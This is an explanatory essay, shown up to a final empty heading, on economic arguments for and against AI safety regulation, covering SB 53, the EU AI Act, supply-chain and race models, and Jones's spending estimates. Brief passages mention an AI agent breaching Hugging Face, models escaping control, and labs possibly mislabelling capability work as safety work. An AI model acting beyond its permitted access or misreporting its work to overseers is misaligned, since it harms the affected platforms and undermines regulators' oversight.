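# Economic arguments for AI safety regulation and their political feasibility

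## The economic arguments and the rules they are meant to support

Economic arguments for AI safety regulation are arguments that governments should impose legal duties on AI developers because the duties repay their cost by preventing losses, improving public finances, building public trust or making competition fairer. A safety requirement is a legal duty meant to prevent serious harm, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents, submitting to an outside audit or holding a model back. Most existing and proposed requirements apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Opponents also make economic arguments, mainly about cost and competition.

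The European Union and some American states already have binding rules. The US federal government relies on promises. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, largely about internal and external safety audits. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by December several bills were circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into law or on preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one.

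### What the rules require

The mildest rules require a company to publish what it does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, though the developer largely decides what the plan contains. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

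That Act sets a specific and fairly low threshold for "catastrophic". The term covers a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Other writers use the same word for human extinction, and an economic argument that works at one scale may fail at the other.

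The EU's AI Act is more prescriptive about testing. Article 55, reprinted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of such models to evaluate them by standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Some American proposals would add a compulsory outside audit. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from the developer Anthropic under which evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers.

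The heaviest requirement is a limit on release. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme step available to the Commission. American drafts differ over who should hold such a power. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal judge. Senate negotiators also want the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

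These duties differ greatly in cost. Publishing a plan takes staff time, while a blocked release can cost a developer the income from its main product. Evidence that publishing plans is cheap therefore doesn't show that blocking releases is cheap too, but people who argue about "regulation" in general often conflate the two.

Thresholds determine who must comply. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk", a figure now under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, sets its thresholds in dollars, at $100 million in computing costs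 and, for the operator, $500 million in revenue from the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) trace the AI supply chain from chip makers and cloud providers to the businesses and people who use a model. They advise lawmakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent each harm, and warn that rules early in the chain are less precisely targeted. Whoever carries the legal duty, customers are likely to bear part of the burden through higher prices or later products.

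### Why developers may invest too little in safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person who did not consent, that person suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the system. The developer therefore has less reason to spend money on prevention.

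Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it does not leave less for others. A low risk of an AI-assisted epidemic would be an example, because a country benefits from it whether or not it paid for the precautions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that companies and states may therefore free-ride, spending little on safety in the hope that others will spend more. The paper allows that a great power with enough at stake might pay for safety standards by itself and also benefit others, although great powers that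 act without coordination may provoke each other into developing AI faster.

That last possibility is a competitive race, in which each party moves faster than it would if it trusted its rivals to slow down. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar choice when they expect other countries to do without comparable rules. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* relays a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperation. The outcome is not inevitable, as incentives and market structure may determine whether developers put speed or safety first, according to a working paper summarised by UChicago Harris (2026).

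Which rule would help depends on what causes the danger. A single country can make its own developers pay for harm to bystanders, but if the danger comes from a race between countries, a rule in one of them slows that country and leaves the danger in place elsewhere.

### Arguments for safety requirements

Advocates draw five economic arguments from this material, some more directly than others.

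If developers bear the full cost of precautions but only part of the cost of accidents, they will take too few precautions. A legal duty to take more can correct this market failure. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of most AI regulation, accepts that rules should correct demonstrated market failures where the benefits exceed the costs, so the dispute is over whether the evidence meets that standard.

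Safety rules can prevent large losses. If a requirement lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, it would save an average of $1 billion a year, which would pay for a good deal of testing. These probabilities and losses are hard to estimate because, as Baker Botts noted, none of the incidents that leading developers had disclosed by November 2026 involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths.

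Rules can encourage people to adopt AI by building trust. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back the use of AI. California's legislature found in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance competition and public trust.

Rules can protect public budgets or raise money for them. A state that would have to step in after an uninsured disaster carries a contingent liability, a cost it must pay only if the disaster happens, and prevention reduces that liability. The argument for raising money has less to do with safety. Crowell & Moring describe proposals from Senator Mark Warner that would direct money connected with data centres to worker retraining and tie data-centre tax benefits to efficiency, neither of which would make a dangerous model safer.

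Rules can give firms predictability and a level playing field, where rivals bear the same duty and cannot undercut a company that already takes care. Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has made the predictability argument to industry by presenting a choice between one federal rule and fifty state ones.

The argument from trust is in tension with the argument from market failure. If safer models simply sold better, developers would make them safer without a law, and there would be no market failure to correct. The argument from trust justifies compulsion only if buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, or if one company's accident drives customers away from every company. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for the point about buyers, because they find that developers withhold much of what they know about training and internal tests.

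A rule can also provide a level playing field without predictability. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond the federal standard. The federal minimum he favours would prevent undercutting, but companies would still have to monitor fifty state legislatures.

### Arguments against them

Compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, tests, documents and audits to meet a rule. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* warns that premature and inconsistent state laws threaten "massive compliance costs, legal uncertainty, and barriers to entry", and points to more than 1,000 state bills. The number of bills is a poor measure of what safety requirements cost. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects as different as deepfakes and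 rogue AI systems. The objection to inconsistent laws is stronger. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who says that a business may not be able to comply with every state privacy law by obeying the strictest one. Taken alone, however, this objection supports having a single rule as much as it supports having no rule.

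Delay cost is what developers and users lose when a rule postpones a model's release, and it is part of a wider argument about lost innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually reward innovation too little, and that overly strict AI rules worsen the underinvestment and discourage experimentation. The Cato Institute says AI may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, with benefits that spill over into the rest of the economy. Some libertarians recommend "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* describes as limiting government to existing law and voluntary standards.

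This is also an argument from externalities, but it concerns benefits rather than harms. If much of the value of a new model goes to people who never paid for it, the market produces too little innovation for the same reason that it produces too little safety. Theory cannot determine which gap is larger. Critics who take this uncertainty seriously, such as the International Center for Law & Economics, ask for expiry dates and periodic reviews in any new law. Bengio and colleagues describe the uncertainty as a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed.

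Fear of losing ground to China adds a strategic reason to the argument about delay. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal scholarship on how the fear of losing a technology war feeds the claim that stricter digital rules would weaken national power. In Europe, Mario Draghi's review of EU competitiveness similarly urged member states to close the innovation gap with both the United States and China. The argument assumes that the rule in question would slow developers appreciably and that the rival would not adopt a similar one. Neither assumption is obviously true, and Bengio and colleagues name China among the jurisdictions that have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations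 and incident reporting.

Opponents also say that rules entrench large firms, because a small company has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. Lawmakers have tried to meet this objection with the thresholds, and SB 53 expressly aims to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The thresholds protect small firms well enough but do less for a challenger about to cross them. *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues the opposite, blaming the market power of the dominant social media companies on late regulation.

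People who care most about safety may object to relying on economic arguments. If a rule is justified because it helps the industry grow, that justification fails wherever safety conflicts with growth, and legislators may keep the profitable precautions and drop the others. A ban on superintelligence, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, could hardly be justified by faster adoption. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, at a time when the industry believed that safety did not sell. If lawmakers had required only the safety features that paid for themselves in sales, Ford's experience would have counted against requiring seat belts. The objection applies most strongly to the arguments from trust and competitiveness. It applies less to cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's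 costs and benefits to everyone and puts a money value on lives saved, although the choice of that value then matters a great deal.

### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

An economic argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It is persuasive if it changes what governments do. An argument can easily have only one of these qualities. For example, a finance ministry may ignore a sound argument, and a legislature may pass a good law because of an unsound one.

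Testing whether an economic argument is sound takes different evidence from testing whether it persuades. Economic models, cost-benefit calculations, compliance estimates, studies of past regulation, and data on insurance and public budgets all help to show whether an argument is sound. Evidence of what persuades comes from experiments on public opinion, earlier international negotiations and the record of AI lawmaking. Blomquist and colleagues make claims of both kinds when they write that markets under-provide safety and that the language of public goods may motivate governments to commit resources. Their reasoning about free-riding supports the claim about markets, but the theory of public goods does not show whether ministers respond to such language.

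Much political advice is about framing, or which consideration to put first when presenting the same policy. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their AI proposals with a White House framework on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. That could be good political advice even if every economic argument for safety requirements were false.

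The lawmaking record does not easily show how much economic arguments influence legislators, because events influence them too. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. Either the breach or public opinion might move a legislator whom economic arguments had not persuaded. Experiments that present the same policy under several frames can isolate the effect of an argument, but their results for survey respondents may not apply to ministers.

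## Economic models of whether firms invest enough in safety

Whether a developer spends too little on safety depends on who bears the cost of accidents and who earns money by preventing them. Economists study this with small mathematical models, in which they specify what each firm wants and the order in which firms act, then calculate what each firm would do with and without a rule. Such a model can show under what conditions a safety requirement's benefits could exceed its costs, but not whether a particular requirement meets those conditions, because the modeller has to assume the relevant costs and probabilities. Models of AI safety reach opposing conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions, and often a single assumption determines the result.

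### A provider and a specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both. The provider then decides how much to spend on performance and on safety, and the specialist builds on the result. The two firms divide the revenue from the finished product in a fixed proportion, but if either walks away, neither earns anything. Each firm tries to maximize its share of the revenue minus its own costs, and buyers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer.

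In the paper's simplest example, the firms split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding safety costs the square of the amount added. Because each firm receives only half the revenue from the safety it adds, it stops at 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.45, below the 0.5 the market already reaches, and puts the duty on the specialist alone. The specialist must then reach 0.45 even if the provider adds no safety. A provider that invests nothing still collects half the revenue, or 0.225, at no cost. If it invested as before, it would earn 0.25 and spend 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. The provider therefore stops investing, the specialist does the legal minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In this example,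 any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would.

A floor above 0.5 does raise safety, but the specialist carries the extra cost and may abandon the product if the floor is too high. Both firms can gain if the rule binds them both. If each added 0.5, for a total of 1, each would earn 0.25 from safety after costs, instead of 0.1875. They cannot reach this outcome through an informal agreement, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by cutting its contribution to 0.25. The provider foresees this and contributes less too. A law can prevent both cuts by requiring 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations, this pair of floors gives the highest combined profit.

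The problem extends beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires if costs rise with the square of effort and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Letting the firms renegotiate how they share revenue doesn't solve the problem. The proof that both firms can gain requires a slightly stricter condition, which excludes cases where work on safety makes performance much cheaper and the market already rewards doing both.

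A law can therefore be useful even where safer products sell better, because two firms that share revenue may underinvest in safety that their customers are willing to pay for. But the game includes no bystanders, so it does not model externalities. The gain to both firms would also disappear if buyers did not care about safety.

These results bear on whom lawmakers should regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules early in the supply chain are less precisely targeted, but a rule that applies only at the end of the chain lets the provider leave the work to others. A regulator would also need to know how safe products would be without the rule, since the same floor of 0.45 would help in a market that otherwise reached only 0.3. The economic model also assumes that a specialist can only add to safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that adapting an AI model can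 weaken its safeguards.

### Customers who pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfire. In this model, one provider serves several competing firms, which use its AI in their own businesses. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and chooses how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or penalties, but do not directly cost the provider anything. Tsoy's example of an accident is a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking.

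The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves its customers money and they will pay a higher fee for it. But the provider captures only part of that saving, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately and none pays for the benefit to the others. By contrast, competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on their own safety work than would maximise the industry's profit.

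In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the firms has no effect if it is below the level they would reach anyway. A standard above that level raises safety and never reduces the provider's investment. However, a strict standard cuts profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simpler cost function and their omission of competition and bargaining among the firms. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is how firms respond when the provider does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, until a legal floor forces it to fill a gap. Tsoy's firms fill the gap without a legal requirement, because they keep training the model until more training would cost more than the accidents it prevents. A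 weak floor therefore doesn't change the provider's calculation. Bargaining matters too, since a provider that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. Which game is closer to reality depends on whether firms that build on a general model do more safety work when their supplier does less, which can be measured.

Tsoy's conclusions apply to ordinary errors, whose frequency falls predictably as developers add training data. The paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. This seriously limits its use in debates about frontier developers, because the provider's incentive comes entirely from losses that its customers suffer. A travel agency loses bookings when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it has no reason to pay the provider to prevent a stranger from using the same underlying model to help design a pathogen, because the agency suffers no particular loss from that.

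Even for ordinary work, customers may not notice the accidents they should be paying to avoid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking its output still takes scarce human time. As the gap between the cost of automating and the cost of checking widens, a firm can profit by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, leaving part of the risk to everyone else. Early products such as chat and short pieces of code largely avoided this problem because users could check them in seconds. If the paper is right, the pressure Tsoy describes should weaken as AI systems take on longer tasks.

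### Races between developers

Both supply-chain models have a single provider, so they leave out competition between frontier developers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) surveys a separate group of models of why racing developers may neglect safety. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), each firm chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. In Jensen and colleagues' (2023) model, developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance.

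A made-up example shows how such a race can go wrong. Two equally matched developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If only one skips a safety step, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, but each developer that skips it adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. When both take the step, each expects to earn $50 billion. A developer that skips it alone expects $63 billion. Both therefore skip it, and each expects only $40 billion.

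A rule that binds both developers restores the $50 billion. A rule that binds only one still halves the risk of disaster, but leaves that developer expecting $27 billion, which explains why a developer would want the rule to bind its competitor too. This conclusion depends on how much time the safety step takes. If skipping it raised the chance of winning to only 55%, neither developer would gain by skipping it, and no law would be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

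### When to adopt a risky technology

Some safety requirements control when a technology may come into use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will be disastrous. If it is, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses decides when each sector should switch.

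In this model, society learns about the danger simply by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, the estimated chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance falls to about 8%.

The planner lets a sector switch once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming, the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and the lasting loss it would then suffer. The example starts with 20%, 5% and 50% for the first three, which gives a 0.5% chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. That small chance can outweigh the benefits because the damage in the example is one to five times a sector's output and continues indefinitely.

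A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains ahead. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

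The delays are long largely because the discount rate is 4% a year. Damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly shrinks when discounted at 4%, so losses in the distant future make up most of the total. For a sector in the middle of the damage range, the expected loss from using the technology for one year at the outset is about one year's output in the slower case and more than five years' output in the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution. They chose the 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser harms.

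Private firms in this model switch too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy, so the sector that should wait longest might be among the first to adopt.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that waiting is enough to learn. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first depends on how widely people use the technology. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4. Full use in the first period then has an expected value of minus 0.2. But it reveals whether the technology is harmful, so society can keep the technology only if it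 is safe, which has an expected value of 0.7 in the second period. A planner should therefore adopt the technology despite the expected loss in the first period, as long as society can still withdraw it.

Much therefore depends on whether adoption can be reversed. The table compares first-period adoption in Gans's results with adoption in a world where society learns nothing.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
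|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; possibly faster if the planner expects a net loss |
| From time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if the planner expects a net loss |

Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble problems that earlier technologies caused. The argument is reasonable for these harms, particularly where they depend on how people respond and a laboratory cannot reproduce that behaviour. It fails for human extinction, since nobody would be left to act on what the first period revealed. Supporters of a release rule aimed at preventing extinction can therefore cite Acemoglu and Lensman, but those who want a rule to limit misinformation need to answer Gans. Safety tests before release matter in either case, and Gans suggests that policy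 could usefully aim to make them more accurate, because testing may be the cheapest way to learn.

Gan describes a 2026 model by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which a firm learns both by doing and by waiting. The recommended policy is a speed limit that adapts over time.

### Taxes and disagreement about risk

If firms adopt a technology too early because others bear part of the damage, a tax equal to that part should correct the timing. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this works in their model if the government can set a different tax for each sector. A uniform tax can delay adoption in every sector but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. When that order is wrong, they find that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving the market alone.

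Their tax formula assumes that firms and the government agree on how likely a disaster is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles drop that assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. As Gan summarises it, they show that taxes are not enough when developers' beliefs about risk differ.

A charge that a developer pays only after causing harm is too weak a deterrent if the developer underestimates the risk. Suppose the charge is $100 billion, society puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100, and the developer puts it at 1 in 1,000. The expected charge is $1 billion by society's estimate, but the developer plans for $100 million and takes too few precautions. A tax paid in advance avoids this problem, but the government would have to set it high enough to offset the developer's optimism. If developers also disagree with one another about the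 risk, a single rate would be too low for some and too high for others.

This gives lawmakers a reason to prefer direct duties to taxes, because a required test or a limit on release binds a developer however optimistic it is about the risk. But the argument depends on the accuracy of the regulator's own risk estimate. If the risk is as low as the developer believes, the duty imposes costs for little benefit, whereas a charge for actual harm would have cost the developer little.

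### Who should give up the computing power

Safety research uses computing power, or compute, that a developer could use for something else. Jones has calculated how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, and Gan asks where the resources should come from. In Gan's model, a single AI lab starts by using 50% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 5% for research that makes them safer, and 45% for services to customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

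A firm can free up compute for safety by providing less service to customers now, which keeps capabilities on schedule, or by doing less capability research, which slows progress. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the period spent at each dangerous level and makes customers wait longer for the finished technology.

Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, at a point where safety already receives about 15% of compute. Taking a little more from research reduces the danger 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. The effect on customers depends on how much of research's compute can serve them once capability research is complete. If all of it can, delaying research makes customers wait longer for that compute, and they lose 68% more in services than if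 the compute for safety had come from them directly. Taking it from customers then sacrifices fewer services for the same reduction in danger. If none of research's compute can serve customers, taking from research loses 6% less in services, and research should give up compute as well.

The funding threshold is the share of compute going to customers after capability research ends at which customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute. In Gan's main scenario, it is 63.5%. Above the threshold, the compute should come from customers, and below it some should also come from capability research. The threshold rises as the regulator allows larger cuts in service, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. It also depends on how the lab divides its compute at the start. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than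 serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that capability research would be the better source for a lab like Anthropic, even if customers could use all the compute it freed. This conclusion treats that spending as mostly capability research, though some of it goes to safety work and internal use.

Gan assumes the probabilities of catastrophe rather than estimating them. The main scenario uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. An alternative scenario uses 25%. Under the regulator's main limit on lost services, moving compute from customers to safety early lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in the main scenario and from 25% to 14% in the alternative. These reductions depend on another judgement from the same example, that a much more cautious approach would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.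 Gan treats that approach as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as this, slowing capability research would no longer reduce the danger more than taking compute from customers would.

The threshold is the same under both starting probabilities, so people can accept the funding advice without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Putting it into practice requires a regulator that can see how a lab uses its compute and can enforce the allocation. In Gan's model, the lab has no aims of its own and carries out the allocation, but a real developer might label capability research as safety research. Gan acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart, since legitimate safety work can also make models more capable.

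## Cost-benefit calculations for reducing catastrophic risk

To decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, a government needs estimates of how likely one is, how far spending would reduce the risk, and how much the lives saved are worth in money. Economists have tried to calculate this spending with the method that government agencies apply to everyday safety rules. Their calculations mostly concern human extinction or the deaths of billions, whereas under California's SB 53 an incident with more than 50 casualties can count as catastrophic.

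### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together save one life on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists infer such figures from choices people make about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, so the figures don't measure what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

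US agencies that make safety policy routinely value each death prevented at $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which cites the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation. An agency multiplies this value by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent. At $10 million per death, a rule that would prevent 20 deaths a year has a benefit of $200 million a year, which the agency compares with the rule's cost.

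Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same arithmetic to extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). Because that payment protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, people could reasonably spread it out. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be appropriate, though this doesn't account for how well the spending works.

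### Jones's estimate

Jones makes that allowance with a short formula:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious figure of 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The risk is 1% over two decades, and a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so a country should spend at least 1.8% as much on reducing the risk as it spends on consumption.

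The full model gives a much higher figure. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption and prevention for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each full year's GDP spent on prevention removes half of the removable risk that remains. The person cares only about people alive today. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,400 per American, each year. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

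Most of the gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from different values for effectiveness. The short formula uses 0.01, while in the full model effectiveness is 0.275 at the best level of spending. Neither number comes from data on AI safety spending. Jones chose 0.01 as a plausible minimum, and 0.275 follows from the assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve.

The idea for the calculation came from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Another weakness of the comparison is that people in 2020 could see the deaths and knew that staying at home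 reduced infections, whereas no one knows of an equally dependable precaution against AI.

### What changes the answer

Jones varies one assumption at a time and recalculates the best level of spending.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
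| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of a life is $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of a life is $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
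| Danger comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Counting one future generation the size of today's population makes the largest difference. It has the same effect as tripling the value of life.

Among the other assumptions, the starting risk matters most in practice. The model multiplies it by the removable share and the value of life, so halving any of the three gives the same 8.3%, but people disagree far more about the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His equation gives spending of about a third of GDP at a 5% risk and zero at any risk below about 0.24%.

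Jones also offers a rule of thumb for when a country should spend nothing. The rule uses the product of three numbers: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, even the first dollar costs more than it gains. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6.

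The recommended spending can therefore change abruptly. If spending a year's GDP on AI safety would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, the table's optimum is 7.2% of GDP, but if it would eliminate 15%, the same equation gives zero. No study could distinguish 15% from 20%, because nobody has ever spent anything close to that much on AI safety.

The zero result may also understate what small budgets can achieve, because Jones's equation does not include cheap measures that a government could take first. In the baseline, spending 1% of GDP for a decade lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.97%. If a few inexpensive precautions lowered it as much, they would be worth buying even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

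To allow for uncertainty about several assumptions at once, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk, for example, was drawn uniformly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

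These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. Only one run in 20 of the main simulation started with a risk below 0.1%, so the results give little weight to the view that extinction is very unlikely. Each run finds the best budget for a government that knows the size of the risk and the effect of its spending. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so the average across runs is not a recommended budget. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right amount was.

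Other economists question the value Jones places on a life. Joshua Gans reports that when Jones presented the paper at a conference, the economist Judy Chevalier proposed inferring this value from what society spends on protection against asteroids, which implied about $750,000 per life. With that figure and Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best spending on AI risk is zero, because spending is justified only if a life is valued at about $2.4 million or more. However, society may spend too little on asteroid protection. Using current spending to measure the value of a life assumes that governments already spend the right amount, which is the point in dispute.

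### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

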